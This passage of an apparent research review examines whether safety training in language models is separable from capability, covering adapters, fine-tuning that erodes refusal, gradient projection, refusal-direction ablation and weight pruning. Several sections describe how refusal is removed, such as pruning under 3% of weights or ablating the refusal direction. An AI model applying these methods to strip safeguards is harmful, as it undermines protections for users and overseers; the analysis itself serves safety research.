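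Two studies, one by Mou and colleagues and one by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, did the first half of such a test by training adapters and full models on the same safety data. But the comparisons described earlier measured safety before any further fine-tuning.

*LoX* (2025) reports that models trained on more safety examples, within a range of 22,500 to 65,600, kept more of their safety after further training on GSM8K. An adapter trained on a few thousand examples could therefore look fragile beside a commercial chat model simply because it had less safety training. To avoid this, both versions in a comparison must be trained on the same safety data.

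The two versions would also need to start with similar refusal rates, whereas Mou and colleagues' supervised adapters started out less safe than their fully trained models. With a lower starting refusal rate, the adapter would reach any given failure rate first even if both versions lost refusal at the same pace. Longer or stronger safety training might correct this weaker start.

Further fine-tuning could plausibly remove safety training more easily or less easily when it is held in an adapter than when it is spread across all the weights. Safety training in all the weights changes many directions, so a later update that disturbs a few of them may leave enough of the rest to keep the model refusing. An adapter concentrates the changes in a few directions, and refusal could be lost quickly if later training affects those. But later training is also less likely to affect those few directions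 by chance, especially if the new skill relies on others. The comparison by Huang and colleagues cannot settle this, since both of their arrangements held the safety training in an adapter.

### Steering later training away from refusal

If later training causes the damage, an operator can try to restrict that training. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) did this for models that learn several subjects in turn. It used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the safety training was in the models' own weights and only the new subjects went into adapters.

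Each model was trained on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples per subject. The safety score averages three tests: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. On Llama, training with ordinary adapters lowered the score from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. After two more subjects, finance and science, it was 24.9.

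*SafeAnchor* limits the directions in which each new adapter can learn. Guo and colleagues take 500 examples, which include both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. They find the changes to the adapter's numbers that would most affect the model's responses to these examples, and store those directions as the columns of a matrix V. During training on a new subject, they remove the part of each step that lies in these directions:

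g′ = (I − VVᵀ)g

where g is the gradient, the step that the new data alone would call for, and g′ is what remains of it. After each subject they update V, because the directions that matter for safety may have moved.

This strict version kept the safety score at 79.6 after three subjects, but the average score on the new subjects fell from 62.7 to 58.3. Guo and colleagues relaxed the restriction in layers that mattered less for safety. They also added a penalty for changing the model's responses to the safety examples and a short round of extra safety training whenever refusal dropped too far. The full method reached 85.2 on safety and 61.4 on the new subjects.

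| Method on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score after three subjects | Average score on the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Vaccine | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 10% safety examples in each subject's data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| *SafeAnchor* | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The third row suggests that the restriction does more than reinforce the model's safety training. Adding safety examples to each subject's data recovered less than half of the loss, while the strict restriction alone recovered about three-quarters of it.

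The drop in the combined safety score overstates how much refusal was lost. With ordinary adapters, the total across the three tests fell from 274.2 points out of 300 to 130.8, a loss of 143.4. Refusal can account for at most 100 of those points, so at least 43 came from truthfulness or bias. The starting score is also surprising, because even with perfect results on the other two tests it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74.2, which looks high for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Guo and colleagues also report an improvement on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, where the model scored 81.3 with their method and 38.7 with ordinary adapters.

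Training put each new subject into an adapter and left the original chat weights unchanged, so subtracting all the subject adapters would restore the chat model and its refusals. The decline that Guo and colleagues measured is therefore another case in which behaviour was lost but not erased, this time with the safety training in the model's own weights.

*SafeAnchor* might work just as well for a safety adapter. It uses the model's responses to find the directions to protect, so it can be applied without knowing which weights hold the safety training. An operator could merge the safety adapter into a base model and then apply the method. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and refusals trained with a small adapter might be easier to disrupt than those of a commercial chat model.

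## Measurements of the weights: does the safety update lie apart from capability?

*SafeAnchor* kept training on new subjects from changing the weights in the directions that mattered most for refusal. That works well only if an operator can find those directions and the new subjects can be learned without them. Researchers can study this by measuring the weights, but two detailed attempts seem to give opposite answers. Mou and colleagues found that the update in a safety adapter was almost perpendicular to the strongest directions of the original weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that the directions safety training changed most also helped a model learn mathematics and learn to answer harmful questions.

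### Singular vectors and subspace overlap

Singular value decomposition ranks a matrix's input directions by strength, and it also pairs each one with an output direction:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the amount of the input that lies along the input direction vᵢ by the strength σᵢ, then adds the result to the output along the output direction uᵢ. Like the input directions, the output directions are perpendicular to one another.

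To compare two matrices, researchers take the strongest few directions of each and work out the cosine between every pair. A cosine of 0 means the two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they are the same. Eight directions from each matrix give 64 cosines, which have to be reduced to one number somehow. Mou and colleagues take the largest. Ponkshe and colleagues use an average overlap instead:

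overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions chosen from the two matrices, and the numerator is the sum of the squared cosines. The result is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger.

These two numbers can differ widely. If two eight-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the largest cosine can be 1, but the overlap is only 1/8. Two identical subspaces can have a largest cosine of only 0.35, if each direction in one set is spread evenly over the eight in the other. A very low maximum is easier to interpret, because if none of the 64 cosines exceeds 0.1, the overlap cannot exceed 0.08.

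### The safety update against the original weights

Mou and colleagues measured how similar the eight strongest input directions of the update were to those of the original weights in every attention and feed-forward matrix, and reported the five highest values for each model. These were typically below 0.1 with adapters and generally above 0.4 with full-parameter training. Adapters trained on finance or programming were also closer to the original weights than the safety adapter was. Mou and colleagues attribute the small loss of capability from their safety adapters to this separation.

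Their argument splits an input x into a part x₀ that lies in the original weights' subspace and a part x_Δ that lies in the update's:

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ + [W₀x_Δ + ΔWx₀]

The bracket holds the interference, and it vanishes if the two subspaces are perpendicular.

The argument holds only if the update is perpendicular to every direction that W₀ responds to, which is normally the whole input space, but the measurement covers only eight directions. The average squared response of W₀ to a random direction is the average of its squared strengths, which is not close to zero. The first term in the bracket, W₀x_Δ, is also harmless, because the original model computes it with or without the adapter. Only ΔWx₀, the adapter's effect on ordinary inputs, can damage an existing ability. Its size depends on what the ordinary inputs look like, and the strongest directions of W₀ are an indirect guide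 to that.

For a more direct measurement, they ran 400 benign and jailbreak prompts through each model and recorded how far the internal vector for the last token had moved from its original position. Supervised training with an adapter moved the vectors less than full-parameter training did on benign prompts, and more on jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the adapter acted selectively, although some of the fully trained models' movement on benign prompts may simply be because they were about to refuse. In most layers the adapter's update was larger than the one from full-parameter training, so smaller changes don't explain its selectivity.

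### What chance would produce

The LoRI adapters relied on random directions in a large space being nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

The figures that Mou and colleagues report are the highest of many, so the fair comparison is with the highest of many random cosines. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven such matrices in each, or 224 in total, and 64 cosines per matrix make 14,336. Among that many random cosines, the largest should be about four times the typical size:

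4 × 0.016 ≈ 0.06

A safety update pointing in random directions would therefore also score "below 0.1". Mou and colleagues compare their adapters with full-parameter training and with the ideal score of zero, but not with this random baseline. Their result rules out a large overlap with the eight strongest directions, but it is only weak evidence that training put the safety update somewhere apart from capability.

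An adapter can also be expected to have nearly random input directions, because these depend on A, which starts out random. If training changes A only slightly, the directions stay close to random whatever the adapter has learned. LoRI adapters performed well with A frozen, so an adapter can work without much change to A.

Full-parameter training has no such random start. For a single example, the gradient for W is an error vector multiplied by the input x, so the input directions of the update come from the vectors the layer receives. Pretraining built W₀ from the same kind of step, which could produce cosines above 0.4 for any training data, safe or not. Researchers could easily check both explanations by taking the same measurement on an untrained adapter and on a model with all its weights fine-tuned on finance data.

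The comparison with finance and programming adapters is harder to dismiss, because all three kinds of adapter started from a random A. Training on finance and programming turned the input directions further towards the original model's strongest ones than safety training did. The cause may be the subject matter, as Mou and colleagues believe, or those runs may have moved A further from its starting point.

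A high similarity score can also be misleading. Mou and colleagues trained adapters with ranks from 4 to 20 and varied the number of directions they compared. The similarity stayed near zero until that number exceeded the adapter's rank, then rose substantially. The rise came from the extra directions, which have a strength of zero and so cannot affect any output.

### Do safety directions also serve other learning?

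Ponkshe and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns something after its safety training. They used five models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) and derived candidate safety directions from two updates to the weights. The first, the alignment update, was the difference between a developer's base model and its instruction-tuned version. They produced the second, a narrower safety update, by training base models on the answers labelled safe in BeaverTails.

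They then trained the safer models further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA or on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Let U hold the k strongest output directions of the alignment or safety update. The later update ΔW_task splits into two parts:

kept: UUᵀΔW_task

removed: (I − UUᵀ)ΔW_task

Adding back one part at a time shows what the model can learn within the candidate safety directions (the first part) and without them (the second). If these directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should depend on them far more than the mathematical update would.

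As controls, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with directions from a random matrix, and with directions picked at random from the alignment or safety update instead of the strongest ones. They measured mathematical ability on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 1 to 5.

By size alone, the candidate directions were unremarkable. They contained about the same share of the later update as random directions did, whether the update was harmful or mathematical. Their effect on behaviour was larger. On Llama-2-7B, the full harmful update raised the rating from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the quarter of directions that were strongest in the alignment update raised it to 2.34, which is 36% of the increase. A random quarter raised it to 1.91, or 10%. The same calculation for all five models, using the published scores, gives:

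| Model | Mathematics gain, alignment directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Harmfulness increase, alignment directions | Harmfulness increase, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply ones in which any update has a strong effect. The results for the two smallest models fit this well, since the alignment directions roughly doubled both harmful and mathematical learning. In the three larger models, they helped harmful learning noticeably more than mathematics, which might suggest some specialisation. However, the mathematics figures are rough. Qwen2.5-7B gained only seven percentage points from the full update, so a one-point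 change in its score moves the share of that gain by about 14 percentage points.

The removal test gives less support to specialisation. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell no faster than it did when they removed random directions, while mathematical accuracy fell faster. An operator who filtered out these directions to protect refusal would therefore lose some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. Two of the Qwen models kept their MMLU scores and rarely refused harmless prompts throughout, so neither general damage nor excessive refusal explains the result. Testing one layer at a time did not reveal a layer where safety could be separated from mathematics.

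Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other, using the average overlap. Safety training and harmful training push refusal in opposite directions. If both did so through a dedicated subspace, their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the mathematics update. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair with the most overlap in any layer of any model. That pair was usually the mathematics and harmful updates. With the narrower safety update, it was the mathematics and safety updates.

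Some of this may come from the training set-up. The mathematics and harmful runs started from the same safety-trained model and used the same settings, which could make their updates more alike. The mathematics run also had five times as many examples.

### How Ponkshe and colleagues trained for safety

None of the safety training in these experiments used an adapter. Ponkshe and colleagues changed all the weights in both their own safety update and the later training.

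Each candidate update also has a weakness. The alignment update contains everything the developer taught the model after pretraining. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 21% to 47%, so it clearly included a good deal of mathematics. We should therefore expect its strongest directions to help with mathematics later.

The narrower safety update avoids that problem but was not very effective. It lowered the harmfulness rating from 4.27 to 3.54 on Llama-2-7B, where the developer's chat version scored 1.74. On Llama-3.2-1B it lowered the rating from 4.13 to 3.41, where the developer's version scored 2.80. An update that improved safety so little is weak evidence about where strong refusal would be stored. Ponkshe and colleagues report the same patterns after training Llama-3.2-1B with DPO, so their results are less likely to depend on one training method.

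### Why both findings can be true

The two studies made different comparisons:

| | Mou and colleagues | Ponkshe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Adapters and all weights | All weights |
| Safety update compared with | The original weights | Updates from later training |
| Directions | Input | Output |
| Number of directions | Usually 8 | From 1% to 99% of the total |
| Meaning of "capability" | What the model could already do | What the model learns next |

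A three-dimensional example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose the original weights mainly use the east–west direction and safety training uses north–south, so the safety update is perpendicular to the original weights. If later training on mathematics also uses north–south, its update overlaps completely with the safety update. Mou and colleagues would then report that the safety update is separate from the original weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues would report that it is entangled with the mathematics update.

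The studies agree fairly well about full-parameter training, the only kind that Ponkshe and colleagues examined. Mou and colleagues found that full-parameter safety training overlapped considerably with the original weights. An adapter's input directions may avoid the original model's strongest ones, but neither study tested whether later training reuses the adapter's safety directions. Such reuse matters more for durability than avoiding those strongest directions, because it affects whether learning medicine or law would disturb refusal.

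### New directions can cause forgetting

Evidence from ordinary adapters suggests that an update can be nearly perpendicular to the original weights and still cause forgetting. In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that low-rank training often gives a weight matrix new leading directions that are nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. They named these "intruder dimensions" and found none after full-parameter training. When they changed the strength of the intruder dimensions, the model's earlier behaviour came back, which suggests that the new directions had caused the forgetting.

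Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder should appear. An update that points along an existing direction strengthens that direction. An update that points elsewhere stays hidden among the thousands of weaker directions until it is strong enough to stand out. For an adapter scaled by s, they predict that this happens at

s* = θ / [(α/r) σ₁(BA)]

Here θ depends only on the strengths of the original matrix, and σ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. If s* is below 1, the intruder is already present when the adapter is applied at its trained strength.

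Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters trained on mathematics or general instruction following, and its estimate was within a factor of two of the true threshold in 82% of cases. For rank-256 adapters at trained strength, the share of layers with intruders was 0% on OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% on Qwen and Llama, and 91% on Mistral.

Xie and Alanwar measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher means worse prediction. For one Llama mathematics adapter, half the layers had a threshold of 1.74 or less. Perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at double that strength and 15,562 at four times that strength. Across 16 adapters, those with lower thresholds began to forget at lower strengths. For changes of equal size, layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it.

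Low-rank training on ordinary tasks therefore often produces new, nearly perpendicular directions, and strong ones do harm. This does not contradict the small loss of capability that Mou and colleagues measured. They examined the update alone, whereas an intruder is a leading direction of the combined matrix W₀ + ΔW, and a perpendicular update creates one only if it is strong enough. Their safety adapters may have preserved capability because they stayed below that threshold. This explanation fits the results for Mistral, which lost the most general knowledge to the safety adapter of their three main models and had the most intruders in Xie and Alanwar's tests. Applying the formula to safety adapters would properly test the explanation.

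### A different correction for each subject

If safety occupied a fixed place in the weights, safety training should change the weights in much the same way whatever else the model is learning. Arazzi and colleagues could check this with their paired adapters, which learned one subject with and without safety examples on a base model. Subtracting one from the other gives a safety correction for each subject:

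correction = ΔW_with safety − ΔW_without safety

In 5,488 matrix-by-matrix comparisons of these corrections across eight subjects on Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine was 0.028, and none exceeded 0.30 in absolute value. The change that made a medical adapter safe had almost nothing in common with the change that made a legal one safe. For comparison, the average cosine between an adapter and the safer version of the same adapter was 0.207.

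The chance baseline is lower here because these cosines compare whole matrices with millions of entries, rather than vectors with a few thousand. Two unrelated updates would typically have a cosine below 0.001, so the corrections seem to share something, though very little.

The corrections also contain more than safety. A cosine of 0.207 between twins is low for two adapters that learned the same subject. If the two updates are equally large, their difference is about 1.26 times as long as either one. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation between training runs, which would make the corrections look less alike than the safety changes they contain. Subtracting one adapter from another trained on the same subject, both without safety data, would show how much of the difference is due to this variation.

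Another result suggests that many different weight changes can produce refusal. Arazzi and colleagues built a tool that rewrites an unsafe adapter's weights to make it safer. One version's changes were on average 0.23 times as long as the true correction and had a cosine of 0.10 with it, so they moved the adapter only about 2% of the way along that correction. Yet attack success fell by 22 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. A low cosine with a known safety update is therefore poor evidence that another weight change will not affect refusal.

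### The refusal direction

Safety may be easier to locate in a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes for a particular prompt, than in its weights. To find the direction that largely controls refusal in many chat models, researchers usually take the average vector for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arazzi and colleagues found that repairing an adapter moved the model's vectors 36.7 units along this direction for harmful prompts, compared with 6.1 for benign ones. The weight changes differed between subjects, but their effect on activations appeared similar.

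Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in activations and found none. They compared the subspaces of activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace. This finding is compatible with a refusal direction, because two groups of prompts can occupy the same subspace and still lie at opposite ends of one direction inside it, which a measure of overlap would not detect. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in one model at one layer, but doubt that they form a stable subspace that survives further training.

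Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether preserving the refusal direction keeps a model safe. They started from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that already refused harmful requests, so the safety training was in the models' own weights. They then trained adapters on three tasks (programming, summarising German news and answering science questions), merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. Without protection, both models answered more harmful requests after this training than at the start, in all six task orders.

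To prevent this, they mixed 500 reminder examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They used the reminders in two ways, separately and together:

loss = task loss + β × (error on the supplied answers) + α × (distance from the original model's predictions)

With β alone, the model learns to give the supplied safe answers, and with α alone, it learns to match the original model's predictions.

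On Mistral, training on the supplied answers lowered attack success by 51.1 percentage points compared with the original model, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Matching the original predictions lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised these refusals by 5.1. It kept the refusal direction closer to where it had been, yet left the model answering more harmful requests than training on the supplied answers did.

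Llama gave a different kind of warning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction from the model's vectors while it was running:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In a model that depends on this direction, refusals should mostly disappear. After training on the supplied answers, Llama went on refusing most of the harmful requests it had refused before, even though the researchers had extracted the direction afresh from the retrained model. Its refusals may have come to rely on several directions, or on layers other than the one they examined.

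## Whether loss of safety under these changes shows that safety is separate from capability

Measurements of the weights have not settled whether safety and capability occupy different parts of a network, so many researchers argue from behaviour instead. Some conclude that refusal and mathematics depend on different parts of the network when a model stops refusing harmful requests but still solves mathematics problems. Others argue that safety and capability overlap, because training on medicine or programming would be unlikely to weaken refusal if they had nothing in common. Both arguments rely on steps that experiments rarely test.

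### The argument from selective loss

The argument for separateness has three steps:

1. A change to the model removes its refusal of harmful requests.
2. The model's capability survives the change.
3. Refusal and capability therefore rest on different structures.

Of these changes, detaching a safety adapter gives the weakest evidence that safety is separate from capability. As the Zephyr and mixed medical adapters illustrated, which behaviour is lost depends on the training data the developer chose. Capability survives because detaching any adapter restores the original weights. The missing control is an adapter of the same rank, trained on as much data for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as answering in rhyme. If detaching it also removes the rhyming and leaves capability intact, the result reflects how adapters work in general rather than a property of safety.

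The dependence may also run in only one direction, since the original model works without the safety adapter but the adapter does nothing useful without the model. The adapter works on vectors that the original network produces by processing the words of the request. Without that processing, the adapter could not distinguish a request for a poison from a request for a cake recipe.

### Equal damage can cause unequal losses

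Merging and further fine-tuning may disturb refusal and capability equally and still appear to damage mainly refusal. As in the toy margin example, a small push can turn a refusal into an answer. It can also turn a right mathematics answer into a wrong one, but a mathematics test mixes easy problems with hard ones, so only some answers change. Suppose every harmful prompt has a margin of 1, while the margins of the mathematics problems are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Lowering every margin by 1.5 would then remove all the refusals but only 15% of the correct answers.

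To rule this out, a study needs to test changes of several strengths and measure both behaviours on a continuous scale, such as the probability the model assigns to a refusal and to a correct solution. One attack success rate and one mathematics score are not enough.

Refusal can decline selectively even when no weights change. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass their internal vectors through the same block of weights several times. The operator chooses the number of passes, or loops, and fewer loops require less compute. The study did not involve adapters, but for comparison it included runs of Qwen3-1.7B, a conventional model, with only some of its layers.

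| Model and setting | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Real help with harmful requests (%) | Mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 loops (full depth) | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 77.5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 2 loops | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 69.2 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 1 loop | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all layers | 80.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 73.3 |
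| Qwen3-1.7B, half the layers | 93.8 | 98.4 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a quarter of the layers | 95.3 | 99.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

With two loops instead of four, the Ouro model kept 89% of its mathematical accuracy but helped with harmful requests about five times as often, even though no part of the network was damaged. Azizi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the internal vectors after one loop. They conclude that the later loops turn this information into a refusal. Refusal may therefore be a distinct step in the computation, but it uses the same weights as the other steps.

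The difference between refusal and mathematics is also less certain than it appears from the two-loop figures. Azizi and colleagues compared how much of each remained at one loop in three models. Refusal clearly fell further than mathematics in only one model, and in the other two the difference was within sampling error.

### What lesion studies can show

Neuropsychologists have long drawn similar inferences from patients with brain damage. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. It is weak evidence for separate systems, because the spared ability may just be easier or more robust.

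A double dissociation adds the reverse case. Patients with damage to Broca's area typically struggle to produce speech but understand it fairly well, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area speak fluently but understand poorly. Each ability survives an injury that impairs the other, so neither is simply more fragile. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* says the usual conclusion is that two brain areas function relatively independently. It adds that, on the classical view, this conclusion assumes the mind is made up of modules, an assumption critics have disputed at length.

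Even a double dissociation does not prove that separate modules exist. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which networks without separable components produced double dissociations. The simulation in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* had no dedicated stores for words and for locations, yet it reproduced a double dissociation between verbal and spatial tasks because it represented the tasks through different features.

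Selective reporting can also produce the pattern. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the same language pathway. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. But one patient scored 95% on naming and 60% on repetition, while another scored 28% and 100%. If only these two patients were reported, they would look like a textbook double dissociation. A researcher who tries many models, random seeds and merging coefficients could find a similar pair by chance, so the pattern needs to recur in new training runs.

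*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* defends the method of learning about a normal system by subtracting a damaged function. It examines a patient, JB, whose brain injury selectively impaired her short-term memory for speech. It concludes that the method works at least for this kind of memory, but leaves open whether it works for more complex abilities.

### Could adapters produce a double dissociation?

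A double dissociation between safety and mathematical ability would require one change that removes refusal but leaves mathematical ability intact, and another that does the reverse.

Detaching adapters could easily produce a double dissociation between safety and mathematics. A developer could train a safety adapter and a mathematics adapter on the same base model, run them together, and detach either one. If the two worked well together, each detachment would remove one behaviour and leave the other. But the developer would have created that separation by storing the updates in two files. As a control, the developer could train one adapter on algebra and another on geometry. If detaching separated those just as neatly, the double dissociation between safety and mathematics would be weak evidence that safety is separate from capability.

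Merging has the same weakness, because the person merging the adapters sets each one's coefficient in advance. It is more useful for showing that the safety and capability updates interact than for proving that they are independent. If lowering the mathematics coefficient changes the refusal rate while the safety coefficient stays fixed, the two updates must interact. Detecting this requires testing each adapter alone at every coefficient, which the merging studies mostly did not do.

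Further fine-tuning could provide the most informative double dissociation, because researchers do not have to decide beforehand which weights belong to safety. They would start two training runs from the same model, with updates of similar size. One run would have to weaken refusal and spare mathematics, and the other would have to do the reverse. This would show that the two behaviours can change independently, but not that they depend on different weights, because two updates can change the same weights in different ways. None of the fine-tuning studies described so far was designed to produce both results.

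A model that loses capability can easily appear to keep its safety if it refuses almost everything. With half its layers, Qwen3-1.7B solved almost no mathematics problems but refused 94% of harmful requests. It also refused 98% of harmless requests, so it no longer distinguished between the two. Tests of whether refusal survived therefore need to include harmless prompts.

The way researchers detect refusals can also create half of a double dissociation. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. Switching off one group of internal features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Switching off another group lowered refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. As a control, switching off random features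 had no effect.

Those figures came from a search for refusal phrases. A language model acting as judge found that the second group had mostly changed the wording of refusals. Formal refusals of questions about the model fell from 65% to 40%, while evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%. The remaining 10% of replies neither refused nor evaded, so the model had not become much more willing to answer.

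### Searching for refusal inside a trained model

When experimenters train safety into an adapter, they choose its location before training. Looking for refusal in a model whose developer trained all the weights is a harder test of whether safety is separate from capability, because nobody chose where in the model refusal would be located.

The best-known early attempt is by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, whose safety training was in the models' own weights. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss L on a set of responses:

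importance = |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|

They calculated this once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary instructions. They then removed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six language-understanding tests stayed above 50%.

The original 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 58%, so a fall to 50% would remove about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tests offer two answers and three usually offer four. A related method removed up to six directions from each matrix while protecting the 96 most useful for ordinary instructions. Attack success under normal use reached 71%, and accuracy remained at 58%.

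This is stronger evidence that safety is separate from capability than detaching an adapter is. But the search excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, so removing the weights it found was likely to leave capability intact. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the single direction most important for refusal lowered it to 38%. Only part of what refusal depends on can therefore be removed without harming ordinary ability.

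The missing control is to run the same search on a behaviour unrelated to safety. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) later ran one with a similar method in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looking for the weights a model needs to write harmful answers rather than those it needs to refuse. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

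When Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge, they could not remove it so cleanly, so the method doesn't find a separable set of weights for every behaviour. Removing a similarly sized random set of weights also failed to reproduce the effect.

Together with the earlier work, this result comes close to a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and answering them. Wei and colleagues removed refusal and left the model able to answer, while Orgad and colleagues removed much of the ability to answer and left refusal in place. But this separates refusal only from harmful answers, not from capability in general. Orgad and colleagues also claim only that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers, not sufficient, because the model collapses if no other weights remain.

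Small removals also need a random control because removing almost any single direction should leave the MMLU score intact. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares removing the refusal direction with removing a random direction in six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and neither changed the MMLU score by more than 2.1 points. The informative test is whether removing a random direction also leaves refusal intact.

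### Where refusal is found and where damage occurs

If refusal were located in a fixed set of weights, freezing those weights during later training should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless instructions. After 50 examples, attack success was 91% whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them. Freezing helped only after very light training, lowering attack success from 53% to 34% with ten examples.

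Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the same idea more directly. They took six instruction-tuned models from four families, each with safety training in its own weights, and fine-tuned them on a small set of harmful questions and answers. To find where refusal could be recovered, they ran the fine-tuned model beside the original and replaced its internal vectors at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this restored almost no refusals at layer 12 but most of them at layer 15.

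This suggests that the damage is in the first half of the network. But when Lee and colleagues then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to 1% or less, and the depth at which it could be recovered moved up to layer 27 or 28. The other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, also refused almost nothing, and the recovery point was again above the frozen layers.

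In unrestricted training, the damage occurred in the same location across runs, but it could also occur elsewhere. Evidence that a change removed refusal in one part of the model is therefore not enough to show that refusal is located there. Testing that claim requires repeating the training with that part frozen and, as a control, with an equal number of layers frozen elsewhere.

Freezing helped when there were few harmful examples. With five, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests if the measured layers were frozen, 16% to 24% if the same number of layers were frozen elsewhere, and at most 5% with no freezing. The location therefore mattered, but the protection had failed by 25 examples. Claims about where safety is located should include the amount of training over which they hold.

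Lee and colleagues also found that, after the harmful training, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal vectors. But three base models with no refusal training separated the same prompts almost as well as their instruction-tuned versions, so the distinction that survives may come mostly from pretraining. This weakens a popular argument for separateness, which Azizi and colleagues made about their own models, that the safety knowledge survives and only the refusal is lost. Without a base model for comparison, the classifier cannot show what safety training contributed.

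### The argument from unrelated training

The opposite argument is that safety and capability are entangled, because training on ordinary material can weaken refusal. This material has nothing to do with safety, so on this view, learning it must have changed something that refusal depends on.

Loss of safety under these changes does not by itself show that safety is separate from capability. In the two-adapter arrangement, a new adapter can outweigh a safety adapter whose weights are unchanged. The new update has to affect the model's final choice between refusing and answering, but it need not use the same weights or directions as the safety update.

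The missing control is a random update of the same size to the same matrices. If that weakens refusal as much as training on medicine does, the medical content isn't needed to explain the loss. Random damage may reduce safety. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, accuracy fell below 50% and the model became noticeably less safe. A good experiment would also include several tasks, because a shared answer format, such as one-word replies, could affect refusal even if the tasks' subjects were unrelated to it.

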